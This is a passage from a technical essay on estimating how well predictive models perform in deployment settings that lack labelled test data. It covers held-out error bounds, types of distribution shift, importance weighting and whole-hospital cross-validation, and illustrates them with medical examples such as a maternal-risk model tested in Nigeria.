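# Judging whether a predictive model will work where no test data exist

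## What a held-out score measures

A predictive model uses what people can observe about a case to guess something they have not observed yet, such as a diagnosis from a patient's readings or a crop yield from a satellite image. People fit the model to past cases whose right answers they know. They usually keep some of those cases back and count how often the model gets them wrong, which is called a held-out test. Judging the model is much harder when it is used in a setting the past cases did not come from, such as a new hospital, an unmapped region or a storm stronger than any on record, because nobody has right answers from that setting to check it against. This problem is called external validity in the social sciences and distribution shift in machine learning, among other names. Any attempt to solve it starts from the held-out score.

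### A maternal-risk model in Nigeria

*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a model that sorts pregnant women by health risk. Its developers fitted three kinds of model to Asian benchmark datasets and used a fourth to combine their outputs. The inputs were age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose, body temperature and three quantities calculated from the circulation readings. On the benchmark data, the model reached an AUROC of 0.964 (95% interval 0.955 to 0.972). AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly picked high-risk woman a higher score than a randomly picked woman who is not at high risk. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria, the AUROC was 0.865 (0.822 to 0.905).

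The other figures are worse than the 0.865, which would look respectable on its own. With the alarm threshold set so that the model correctly clears 80% of the women who are not at high risk, it flagged 95.7% of the high-risk women in the benchmark data but 74.5% in Nigeria. At that threshold, it would miss about 25 of every 100 high-risk women in Nigeria, rather than the 4 expected from the internal test. The expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted risk and observed frequency, rose from 0.045 to 0.234.

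Among the third of women with the highest blood glucose, Yesil reports an AUROC of 0.581, with an interval (0.430 to 0.732) that includes 0.5, the value expected from random guessing. Some of that fall occurs because women in such a group have similar risks, which makes them harder to rank. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026), a review of fertility models, warns about this effect and recommends checking calibration within subgroups instead. The false-positive rate is the more practical worry, because the model flagged two in three of the women in the high-glucose group who were not at high risk.

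### Terms

The model *f* takes an input *x*, here one woman's age and readings, and returns a prediction *f(x)*. The label *y*, also called ground truth, is the right answer for that case, here whether she is at high risk. A loss is a number for how bad a prediction is given the label. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate.

The source setting is where the developers fitted the model and have both inputs and labels, in this case the Asian datasets. The deployment setting is where people will use the model but labels are missing. The Nigerian hospitals were a deployment setting until someone assembled 382 labelled records there.

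### Why the score is a valid estimate

Think of the source setting as a distribution *P*, which fixes how often each combination of input and label turns up. The model's true error rate *p* is its average loss over all of *P*. A test set is *n* cases that come independently from *P*. If the developers settled on *f* before looking at those cases, the model gets each one wrong with probability *p*, and the number of errors behaves like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. The test error then equals *p* on average, with a standard deviation of

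√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

This argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it holds equally for a rule of thumb and for a neural network with a trillion parameters. This partly explains why Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the whole field as relying on "one simple trick", splitting data into a training set and a test set.

If a model makes 50 errors on 1,000 test cases, its measured error rate is 5%, with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.69 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations, or about 1.4 points, on either side, from 3.6% to 6.4%. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that halving the uncertainty takes four times as many cases, and that reducing the standard deviation to one point takes roughly 2,500 if the error rate is near 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest.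 It adds that thousands of papers a year emphasize improvements of one point or less.

The guarantee also has an exact version that doesn't use the bell-curve approximation. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) restates it from earlier work by Langford. After *k* errors on *n* held-out cases, the true error rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than the largest *p* at which a binomial variable has at least a δ chance of producing *k* errors or fewer. For 50 errors in 1,000 and δ = 0.05, that ceiling is about 6.3%. The same paper notes that researchers have found the held-out estimate surprisingly hard to beat, but that it is "not example conditional at all". The bound covers the average over all cases, so the error rate for women with high blood glucose could be higher.

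The guarantee does not extend to the training cases. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) explains that the standard results break down there because the fitting procedure picks *f* for doing well on those cases, so they are no longer independent trials of a rule fixed in advance. A milder form of the same problem occurs when a team scores forty variants on one test set and reports the best.

A lack of independence is harder to notice. *IyaCare* (2025) describes a platform for maternal care in sub-Saharan Africa whose risk model classified 85.2% of 203 held-out records correctly, plus or minus 4.9 points by the formula above. The records came from a public dataset of 1,014. *Maternal health risk prediction in Bangladesh using machine learning* audited a Bangladeshi dataset of 1,014 records, apparently the same one, and found 562 repeated readings. If copies of a reading are in both the training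 and test sets, the model has already seen some of the test answers, and the 203 records carry less information than records from 203 different women would. *IyaCare* also treats a narrow spread in five-fold cross-validation (84.1% to 86.3%) as confirmation that the model is reliable. Cross-validation repeats the held-out test, using each part of the data in turn as the test set, and here every part came from the same 1,014 records, none of them African.

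Even with clean data, the binomial interval tends to understate the uncertainty of a cross-validated score. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) calls it a lower bound on the real uncertainty because the actual errors in its experiments spread wider. Published scores are often less reliable still. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* appraised 48 studies and found 40 at high risk of bias, 37 of them at least partly because of how they analysed their data. The models with the highest reported discrimination raised the most serious concerns.

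The measured error rate and its interval describe only *P*, the distribution in the source setting. If the test set grew to a million cases and the error stayed at 5%, the interval would shrink to plus or minus 0.04 points, but the error rate at a new hospital could still be 20%. The interval reflects only sampling variation within the source setting, and its formula does not include *Q*, the distribution in the deployment setting.

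### Three ways a setting can change

Distribution shift is any difference between *P* and *Q*. People classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes. One can generate a case by drawing an input and then a label given that input, *P(x)P(y|x)*, or by drawing a label and then an input given that label, *P(y)P(x|y)*. Suppose one hospital fits a maternal-risk model to its own patients and a second hospital wants to use it. The numbers that follow are invented.

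In covariate shift, the frequencies of the inputs change, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. The second hospital's patients are older, but a woman of a given age with given readings is equally likely to be at high risk at either hospital. Suppose the model errs on 2% of women under 35 and 12% of women 35 and over. If the first hospital's patients split 80 to 20 between those groups, the model's error rate there is 4%. If the second hospital's patients split 30 to 70, and nothing else differs within the groups, its error rate there is 9%, even though its error rate for each group is unchanged.

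Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but cases with a given label look the same as before. The second hospital is now a referral centre where 30% of women are at high risk instead of 10%, but its high-risk women have the same sorts of readings as high-risk women elsewhere. A model that flags 90% of high-risk women and 20% of the others at the first hospital will do the same at the second. However, a flag is right 33% of the time at the first hospital and 66% at the second. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the deep-learning textbook, argues that label shift is the natural assumption for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms.

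In concept shift, the probability of each label changes for the same input. For example, obstetricians at the second hospital might call a woman high-risk at a lower blood pressure, so the same readings could have a different correct label. Inspecting the readings alone would not reveal this.

*Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) may contain a real case. It describes a model that checks nurses' notes for signs of self-harm. At one test site, some apparent false alarms were notes that described an overdose with documented suicidal intent but were labelled negative in the reference data. The site may define self-harm differently, or someone may have mislabelled the notes. The evidence is one author's review of the errors, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

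The three kinds of shift tend to occur together when a model is moved to new data. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) tested a model on a large American health survey, where its AUROC was 0.717, compared with 0.794 on its own data. Diabetes was rarer in the survey (13.3% against 18.5%), the inputs had a different spread, and the label was self-reported instead of confirmed by laboratory tests.

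Scores can sometimes rule out a cause. AUROC measures how well a model ranks high-risk women above other women, regardless of how many of each a hospital sees, so pure label shift does not change it. The same is true of sensitivity at a fixed specificity. Both fell in Nigeria, and the two AUROC intervals are far apart. A different share of high-risk women therefore cannot fully explain the drop, but we cannot tell from these figures whether the women or the labelling differed. The choice of source data also mattered. Yesil reports that models fitted to the Kaggle and UCI records had an AUROC of 0.920 in Nigeria, while those fitted to records from another repository, Mendeley, had an AUROC of 0.816.

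That diagnosis was possible only because someone had Nigerian labels.

### How much is missing

"No test data" covers several different situations. Developers may have the deployment inputs but not the labels, as when a hospital hands over 5,000 patient records without outcomes. The same is true when language models answer questions that no person can check, except that those labels may never arrive. In other cases, developers may have only a description of the setting, for example that the new clinic is rural, has mostly patients under 25, and measures glucose with a different device. Or the setting may never have occurred, like a storm more severe than any on record, so nobody can collect data from it yet.

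What an assessor can do depends heavily on which of these holds.

| Step | Unlabelled inputs in hand | Only a description | Never occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| State what must stay the same | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Split source data to resemble deployment | Yes, guided by the real inputs | Yes, guided by the description | Partly, by holding out the most extreme past cases |
| Check for extrapolation | Yes, case by case | Roughly, from stated ranges | Only for imagined or simulated inputs |
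| Estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs | Yes, under assumptions | No | No |
| Perturb inputs and refit the model | Yes | On source inputs | On source or simulated inputs |
| Test on simulated data | Yes | Yes | Yes, often as the main evidence |
| Compare with independent models | Yes, on the real inputs | On source or constructed inputs | On simulated inputs |

Having the inputs helps a good deal, but inputs alone cannot determine a model's accuracy without assumptions about the labels. Refitting appears in every column because models that score equally on a held-out test can still behave differently elsewhere.

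### Good enough for what

Whether a model is fit for use depends on what it is used for. On the Nigerian figures, the model misses a quarter of the high-risk women. In a clinic where a midwife examines every woman anyway and uses the model to decide whom to see first, those misses delay some examinations. If another clinic sends home everyone the model does not flag, women could die. Only the first clinic could reasonably consider using the model, although its scores are the same in both.

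Before any checking starts, the people responsible should write down what decision the model feeds, which kind of error does more harm and how much of it they can tolerate. Rough estimates are enough to begin with. If missing a high-risk woman is 20 times as bad as a needless referral, referral is worthwhile whenever her risk exceeds 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%. That rule only works if predicted risks match actual rates, which a model can fail to achieve even when it ranks patients well. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026), on a model that detects weak pumping of the heart, reports an average predicted risk of 28.4% among outside patients, of whom 8.72% had the condition. The model ranked patients well, but its developers had deliberately over-represented sick patients in training, which pushed every output up. Judging by the size of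 that shift, a raw output of 5% meant a real chance of under 1%, so a clinic applying the 5% rule to the raw outputs would have referred many healthy people. Here, a simple correction fitted on the developers' own data brought the average down to 8.6%.

*Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) gives an example of setting criteria in advance so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. In screening tissue slides, the serious error is to pass an abnormal one as benign, so the researchers set the alarm threshold on their source data to catch at least 94% of slides that were atypical or worse, then applied it unchanged at another hospital. For a second outside collection, they registered their hypotheses in advance, including a margin of 0.10 for how much worse the classifiers could do at telling malignant cases from the rest.

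## Stating what is assumed to stay the same

After the people responsible write down how much error they can tolerate, they need to state what they assume stays the same between the labeled and unlabeled cases. Any estimate of accuracy in the deployment setting depends on such an assumption, even if nobody writes it down.

### Why the inputs are not enough

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) for an assessor who knows far more than any real one does. This assessor knows exactly both the source distribution *P(x, y)*, as if from infinitely many labelled cases, and how often each input occurs in deployment, *Q(x)*, but doesn't know *Q(y|x)*, the chance of each label for a given input in deployment. Accuracy is identifiable if this knowledge and the assessor's assumptions leave only one possible value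 for it. They showed in Proposition 1 that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if the same knowledge and assumptions leave only one possible *Q(y|x)*.

The "if" half holds because anyone who knows *Q(y|x)* can work out how often the model is wrong on each input and average over the inputs. The "only if" half can be shown with two versions of *Q(y|x)* that both fit everything the assessor knows. Among women with one set of readings, say, 60% are at high risk in version 1 and 30% in version 2. A classifier that answers "not high risk" for those readings is wrong 60% of the time in version 1 and 30% in version 2. If its answer for every other disputed input is also the one that is wrong more often in version 1, its overall error rate is higher in version 1. The assessor has the same data under both versions, so any method of estimating accuracy gives the same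 number for both and is wrong about at least one.

The proposition concerns methods that have to work for any classifier. A classifier that chooses between two labels by tossing a fair coin is wrong half the time whatever *Q(y|x)* is, so no method is needed to estimate its accuracy. In general, though, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible predictor for the new setting, because both require *Q(y|x)*. It follows that, without assumptions about the classifier, no single method gives the right accuracy under every kind of shift (Corollary 1). This limit also applies to average thresholded confidence, the method based on the model's confidence scores that Garg and colleagues propose in the same paper.

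Collecting more unlabelled inputs doesn't help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return a set of plausible labels, which should include the true one at a chosen rate for every class. The paper constructs two deployment settings with the same source data and the same inputs, which differ only in where among the inputs one class occurs. A rule that sees no deployment labels behaves identically in both. To reach the chosen rate in both, it has to return larger sets than one of them requires, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs.

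### One flag rate, two error rates

An invented example shows how much the assumption can matter. Suppose a clinic's only input for each person is a test result. The test flags 90% of sick people and 20% of healthy people. In the source setting, half the people are sick, so out of every 1,000 people the test misses 50 sick ones and wrongly flags 100 healthy ones, an error rate of 15%. It flags 550 in total. In deployment it flags 270 out of every 1,000, and nobody knows which people are sick.

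Under covariate shift, a flagged person is as likely to have been wrongly flagged as before, and an unflagged person is as likely to have been wrongly missed. The test was wrong about 100 of the 550 people it flagged (18.2%) and 50 of the 450 it did not (11.1%). It now flags 27% of people, so under this assumption its error rate is 0.27 × 18.2% + 0.73 × 11.1% = 13.0%.

Under label shift, the test still flags 90% of sick people and 20% of healthy ones, so the share of sick people must have changed. If that share is *q*, then 0.9*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.27, which gives *q* = 0.10. The test misses 10% of sick people and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones, so the error rate is 0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 20% = 19.0%.

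| Per 1,000 people | Source | Deployment if covariate shift | Deployment if label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and sick | 450 | 221 | 90 |
| Flagged but healthy | 100 | 49 | 180 |
| Not flagged but sick | 50 | 81 | 10 |
| Not flagged and healthy | 400 | 649 | 720 |
| Wrong answers | 150 | 130 | 190 |

A clinic that tolerates 15% error would accept the test under one assumption and reject it under the other. The true error rate could also fall outside the range of 13.0% to 19.0%. With 27% of people flagged, it could be 0%, if the test flags exactly the people who are sick, or 100%, if it flags exactly the people who are healthy.

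The two assumptions sometimes give the same error rate. A test that flagged 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy would have a 20% error rate under either, given the same source population. Garg and colleagues illustrate their corollary with two overlapping bell curves and state that the assumptions give different error rates for every classifier. That claim is too strong and results from a sign error in their derivation, which doesn't affect the corollary. When the two classes are equally common in the source, a cut-off midway between the curves has the same error rate under both assumptions.

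### Reweighting the source errors

Both calculations are instances of importance weighting. The deployment error rate is the average of the loss *L(x, y)* over *Q*, but the assessor has labelled cases only from *P*. Multiplying and dividing by *P(x, y)* turns the first average into the second:

Σ *Q(x, y)* *L(x, y)* = Σ *P(x, y)* × [ *Q(x, y)* / *P(x, y)* ] × *L(x, y)*.

The ratio in brackets is a weight that measures how much more common a kind of case is in deployment than in the source. The assessor cannot calculate it directly, because *Q(x, y)* involves the missing labels, but either assumption simplifies it. Under covariate shift, *Q(y|x)* = *P(y|x)*, so those factors cancel and the weight becomes *Q(x)/P(x)*. Under label shift, *Q(x|y)* = *P(x|y)*, so the weight becomes *Q(y)/P(y)*.

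In the example, each flagged person has a weight of 0.27/0.55 = 0.49 under covariate shift, and each unflagged person has a weight of 0.73/0.45 = 1.62. The 100 false alarms then count as 49 and the 50 misses as 81, for a total of 130 errors per 1,000. Under label shift, each sick person has a weight of 0.10/0.50 = 0.2 and each healthy person has a weight of 0.90/0.50 = 1.8, so the false alarms count as 180 and the misses as 10.

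With many inputs, analysts often estimate *Q(x)/P(x)* by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from deployment inputs. For label shift, *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) generalizes the equation for *q* to any number of classes. Lipton and colleagues count how often the model predicts each class for each true class in the source, then solve for the class frequencies that would produce its predictions in deployment. The paper notes that epidemiologists used a similar estimator in 1966.

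The model can be inaccurate as long as its answers distinguish the classes, but a weak model magnifies noise. In the example, dividing by 0.7, the difference between 90% and 20%, enlarges any error in the measured flag rate. If a test flags 60% of the sick and 50% of the healthy, the divisor is 0.1, so a one-point error in the flag rate becomes a ten-point error in the estimated share of sick people. If the label is a number such as crop yield, the analyst has to recover a whole curve of ratios instead of a few. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) calls this the most challenging step.

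### When a few cases carry the estimate

Weighting can make an estimate from a large sample as imprecise as one from a small sample. Suppose 1,000 labelled source cases consist of 990 people from group A and 10 from group B, and the deployment population is half A and half B. Each person in A gets a weight of about 0.51 and each person in B gets a weight of 50. One more error among the ten people in B would raise the estimated error rate by 5 percentage points.

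Statisticians summarize this with the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise estimate. With equal weights it is just the number of cases. Here it is about 40, although the assessor has 1,000 labels. For the test in the earlier example, it is about 760 per 1,000 under covariate shift and 610 under label shift, which is a modest loss.

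A high effective sample size can mislead, however. If group B made up only 0.1% of the source population, a sample of 1,000 would contain nobody from B about 37% of the time. All the weights would then be equal and the effective sample size would be 1,000, even though the estimate would leave out half the deployment population. The average weight would reveal the problem, because it would be about 0.5 instead of close to 1.

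Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, tested a steadier estimator on records from American intensive care units. They fitted a model to predict the loss from the inputs, averaged its predictions over the deployment patients, and used the weighted source cases only to correct the model's errors. Some patients at the source hospital had no label, because a laboratory result exists only if a clinician ordered the test. The researchers corrected for this with a second set of weights, which also required them to assume that, among patients with the same recorded inputs, the decision to test was unrelated to the result.

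The researchers compared four estimators at three hospitals with different patient populations. When they simulated the outcomes and so knew the true error, their own estimator had the least bias. On real outcomes, direct weighting gave relatively wide intervals. For a blood marker of heart failure, the new estimator's estimates of the error at two of the hospitals were well above the unadjusted source figure. Nobody can check the real-data estimates, because patients without a test have no label. In further simulations, the researchers deliberately violated the covariate shift assumption, and every estimator became more biased as the violation grew.

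### Inputs the source never had

Weighting requires every kind of deployment case to have some chance of occurring in the source. Suppose a model errs on 2% of group A and 20% of group B in the source, and the deployment population is 40% group A, 30% group B and 30% group C, which the source did not contain. If the error rates for A and B stay the same in deployment, those groups contribute 0.4 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.8 percentage points to the overall error rate. The error rate for C is unknown, so that group could contribute from 0 to 30 points, and the overall error rate lies between 6.8% and 36.8%.

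Assuming covariate shift does not narrow that range, because the source has no label frequencies for group C to carry over. As *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) notes, any labelling of an unseen input gives a valid deployment setting. More unlabelled data would only give a more precise estimate of group C's size.

Software can hide the gap, because a common form of importance weighting rescales the weights to sum to one, which here would give 6.8%/0.7 = 9.7%. That number assumes that the model does as well on C as on the deployment mix of A and B. It is better to report the range and narrow it only with an argument about C. If specialists can justify a maximum error of 40% for that group, the upper end falls to 18.8%. Sometimes the original range is enough for a decision, because a team that tolerates at most 5% error can reject the model and one that tolerates 40% can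 accept it.

Real data rarely divide neatly into three groups. With dozens of continuous readings, almost every new patient has a combination of readings that no source patient had, so the assessor must also assume that similar inputs have similar labels. Measuring how far each new input lies from the training data shows how much the assessment depends on that assumption.

### A bound with a term nobody can observe

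Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped the covariate-shift assumption. They asked how high the deployment error can be for any model in a chosen family *H*, such as all linear rules. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the family satisfies

deployment error ≤ source error + *d*/2 + 4√( (2*v* log(2*m*) + log(2/δ)) / *m* ) + λ.

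- The source error is what a held-out test estimates.
- *d*/2 measures how different the inputs look to this family of models. For any two models in *H*, compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on deployment inputs. The largest difference over all pairs is *d*/2, and calculating it takes no labels.
- The square-root term allows for having only *m* unlabelled inputs from each setting. The number *v*, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family is and equals 10 for linear rules with nine inputs.
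- λ is the lowest total of source error and deployment error that any one model in *H* achieves.

This holds because, if some model is nearly right in both settings, another model's error is close to the rate at which the two models disagree, and that rate cannot change by more than *d*/2 between settings.

λ is the term nobody can observe, because it includes an error rate in the deployment setting. Treating it as small means assuming that one rule in the family works well in both places. The bound is also loose. With nine inputs, 10,000 unlabelled cases from each setting and δ = 5%, the square-root term alone adds 57 percentage points, and even a million cases leave about 7. It is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as an estimate.

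*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010), a second paper from the same year, shows how misleading the observable terms can be. Its example places many points along a line at equal, tiny steps. Source cases fall only on the odd-numbered points and all have label 0. Deployment cases fall only on the even-numbered points and all have label 1. Each model in the family predicts 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The best model for the source makes no errors there, and the two sets of inputs are almost indistinguishable to this family, yet that model is wrong on almost every deployment case. λ is close to 1. Covariate shift holds, because no input occurs in both settings and so no input changes its label. The model would still fail if every point had a tiny probability in both settings, so the failure does not depend on the lack of shared inputs.

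The paper uses constructions like this one to prove two theorems about learning a model for a new setting. Covariate shift and a small *d* together do not guarantee success, and neither do covariate shift and a small λ. In both cases, for every learning method and any sample sizes, some labelling gives the method at least an even chance of an error rate of 50% or more. A small *d* and a small λ together are enough, without assuming covariate shift.

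The theorems are compatible with the work of Garg and colleagues, who count covariate shift with full support among the assumptions that identify accuracy. Garg and colleagues assume complete knowledge of both distributions, while the theorems concern finite samples from a space so large that the same input seldom appears twice. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that the number of samples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. Most of those samples can be unlabelled, which makes the requirement easier to meet.

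The impossibility paper also gives two cases, one where importance weighting succeeds and one where it fails. In both, source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have label 1, except for those between 0.7 and 0.9, which have label 0. The best single cut-off is 0.7, with a source error of 10%, all of it above 0.9. Every deployment input lies above 0.9, so weighting predicts 100% error. This is correct in the first case, where the labels above 0.9 stay the same. In the second case, those labels have all flipped to 0 and the true error is 0%, although the assessor has the same data as in the first.

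### Choosing an assumption

Since the data don't settle which assumption holds, the assessor has to argue for one from knowledge of the subject. Lipton and colleagues pass on a rule of thumb that covariate shift suits models that predict effects from causes, and label shift suits models that predict causes from effects. Label shift therefore suits diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms. If a model predicted pneumonia from cough alone, assuming covariate shift would mean assuming that someone with a cough is no more likely to have pneumonia during a winter epidemic than in summer. Covariate shift is the better fit for a model that predicts heart attacks over the next ten years from age and smoking, because those inputs come first and contribute to the outcome. Many models use both causes and effects as inputs. The Nigerian maternal-risk model used age, which affects a woman's risk, and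 blood pressure, which can be a sign of an existing problem, so neither assumption fits it exactly.

How the two populations came to differ also matters. Suppose researchers built the source dataset for the invented test by recruiting equal numbers of sick and healthy people, and a clinic then uses the test for general screening. The researchers selected people by label, so label shift is the natural assumption, and it gives the 19.0% figure. If the source hospital had instead admitted extra people because they tested positive, it would have selected them by input, and covariate shift would be more plausible, even though the disease causes the test result.

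Label shift often fails in medicine despite the causal argument for it. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. In about a third of them, sensitivity or specificity varied with how common the disease was. In the pooled analysis, specificity (the share of healthy people a test correctly clears) fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each one-point rise in prevalence. At the low end of that range, the invented test's false-positive rate drops from 20% to about 16% in deployment, because fewer people are sick there. The same 27% flag rate then implies that 14% are sick and that the error rate is 15.5%, not 19.0%.

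Differences between patients can have a similar effect. The same article describes an exercise test for heart disease. Among people with systolic blood pressure above 140, a positive result was 3.8 times as likely in those with the disease as in those without it. Among people with blood pressure of 140 or below, it was 17 times as likely. An assessor who records blood pressure can use a weaker assumption, that label shift holds within each blood-pressure group. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that overall error is still identifiable from each group's size, source error rates and new prevalence. The assessor can estimate the new prevalence without labels.

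Unlabelled inputs can refute the label shift assumption. Under label shift, the test must flag between 20% and 90% of people, so a flag rate of 12% in a large deployment sample would rule it out. The check is stricter with more input variables, because the deployment data must look like some mixture of the source's sick and healthy patients. Passing the check does not prove the assumption. Covariate shift has no comparable check, since it is compatible with any pattern of inputs within the source's support. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) concludes that most of its own assumptions have no such check either, and relies on background knowledge of which shifts are plausible.

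Outside statistics can help test assumptions that can't be tested from the inputs alone. In the invented example, covariate shift implies that 30% of the deployment population is sick and label shift implies 10%, so a reliable disease registry could refute either assumption without any labelled cases. A registry figure of 20% would contradict both. Without a further assumption, that figure and the 27% flag rate would only place the error rate between 7% and 47%.

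## Splitting the data to resemble deployment

An assessor can sometimes simulate a model's move to the deployment setting using only labelled data. Suppose developers have records from five hospitals and want to use their model at a sixth. They can fit it to the records from four, score it on the fifth, and repeat this until they have left out each hospital once. This is cross-validation in which each part, or fold, is a whole hospital instead of a random fifth of the records. The score then reflects the ways hospitals tend to differ, including differences nobody thought to state as assumptions.

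### What each split imitates

| What the assessor holds out | Deployment it imitates | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Random cases | More cases from the same places and years | Any change of place or time |
| All records of some patients | New patients at the same hospitals | A new hospital |
| Whole hospitals | A hospital outside the dataset | Equipment or habits that none of the hospitals has |
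| The latest years | The next few years | Changes that have not begun |
| Whole regions | An unmapped region | A climate that none of the regions has |
| The extreme end of a variable | Values somewhat beyond the record | Values far beyond it |

The assessor can also hold out the extreme end of a variable, for example by fitting a model to the driest 90% of fields and scoring it on the wettest 10%. This can expose failures that a random split would miss. A random forest, for example, predicts a number by averaging the labels of training cases, so it can never predict a yield higher than the highest it was fitted to. Repeating the test with cut-offs of 70%, 80% and 90% shows how quickly the error grows past the edge of the training data, although the trend may not continue beyond the wettest field on record. Researchers have tested AI weather models in a similar way by withholding strong storms.

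If a model will be used next year, the natural split is to fit it on earlier years and score it on later ones. Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2025), in *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling*, checked several splits against data from another period. They modeled where a small flowering plant grows in Norway and Sweden, using records from 2003 to 2018. The final test used records from 1994 to 2002, because recent years had more sightings and were kept for fitting. Cross-validation agreed best with that test when the folds were blocks of land 422 km across or clusters of places with similar environments, but the correlations were only about 0.5. Splitting by period as well as by place helped modestly, perhaps because conditions changed only moderately over the study. Because the test data came from before the training data, the result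 is weak evidence about forecasting.

### Holding out whole hospitals

In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) measured how much whole-hospital folds help. They gathered 103,438 electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. In each of five runs, they held out one source to represent the deployment setting. They estimated each model's AUROC from the other four sources, once with random folds and once with whole sources as folds, and compared both estimates with the model's actual AUROC on the held-out source.

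| Model | Average error, random folds | Average error, whole-source folds | Typical error, random folds | Typical error, whole-source folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual neural network | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer neural network | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.001 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

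A positive average error means the estimate was too optimistic. The typical error is the root mean square, which also reflects how much the errors vary between sources. Whole-source folds removed nearly all the bias for three of the models, but the transformer's estimates went from somewhat too optimistic to somewhat too pessimistic. The typical error barely fell for both neural networks, so an estimate that is right on average over five hospitals can still be far off for any one of them.

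This happens because the number of hospitals now limits the precision, however many recordings each one has. Suppose a model's AUROC is 0.90, 0.86, 0.80 and 0.92 at four held-out hospitals. The average is 0.87 and the standard deviation is 0.053. If the AUROCs at these hospitals and a fifth are random draws from the same normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for the fifth is 0.87 ± 3.18 × 0.053 × √(1 + 1/4), or roughly 0.68 up to the maximum of 1. Developers who report only the average omit how much performance could vary at a new hospital.

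Whole-source folds also tend to underestimate the final model's performance slightly, because each test uses a model fitted to one source fewer. Only data from more hospitals would correct this bias, not additional random folds.

### How test answers leak into training

A split imitates deployment only if the training data contain no information about the test answers that would be unavailable in real use. Such information is called leakage, and near-duplicates are a common cause. In the Shandong hospital's data, Leinonen and colleagues found 144 recordings whose patient details, date and diagnoses matched another recording's, 132 of which also had identical signals. A German source had more recordings than patients but no patient identifiers, so the researchers could not keep each patient's recordings on one side of a random split. They also merged databases that came from the same place,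 because otherwise they might have tested on a hospital after training on another database of its patients.

Near-duplicates can look different from each other. Rotated MNIST is a set of handwritten digits turned to six angles, and researchers train on five angles and test on the sixth. The usual version has the same 1,000 digits at every angle, so the model has already seen each test digit at other angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, regarded this as leakage and gave each angle its own digits.

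Overlap in time is easy to miss when labels take a while to arrive. Suppose a model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within a year, and developers fit it to patients discharged in 2023 and test it on those discharged from January 2024. Nobody knew the labels of the December 2023 patients until December 2024, so the model could not have existed when the test period began. An outbreak in spring 2024 would also affect labels in both groups. The developers should leave a one-year gap between the groups, so that the year of follow-up for every patient used to fit the model ends before the test period starts.

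Developers can also leak answers by tuning. They usually try several values for options such as how fast the model learns, and keep the best. If they compare the candidates on the held-out hospital, they are using labels they would not have in deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted in 2020 that some researchers training models for unseen settings had not reported how they chose these options, so they might have used test data. To measure the effect, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 neural networks with nine training methods on seven image datasets. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy in the test setting when they chose options using held-out images from the training settings, and 68.9% when they used labelled images from the test setting.

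The difference was much larger than two points for one method on Colored MNIST, a dataset in which the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from setting to setting. The accuracy of that method, invariant risk minimization, rose from 51.8% to 70.2% when the researchers tuned it on the test setting. The 70.2% is a real accuracy, since they scored the model on different images from the ones they tuned it on, but nobody could have known to pick that model without test labels. When the researchers tuned every method by the same rule, none beat the average for ordinary training by more than one point.

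Choosing the options by holding out whole training settings gave worse results, mostly because of Colored MNIST. Ordinary training averaged 63.8% with this method. A split that works well for estimating accuracy may therefore work poorly for tuning.

### The dispute over maps

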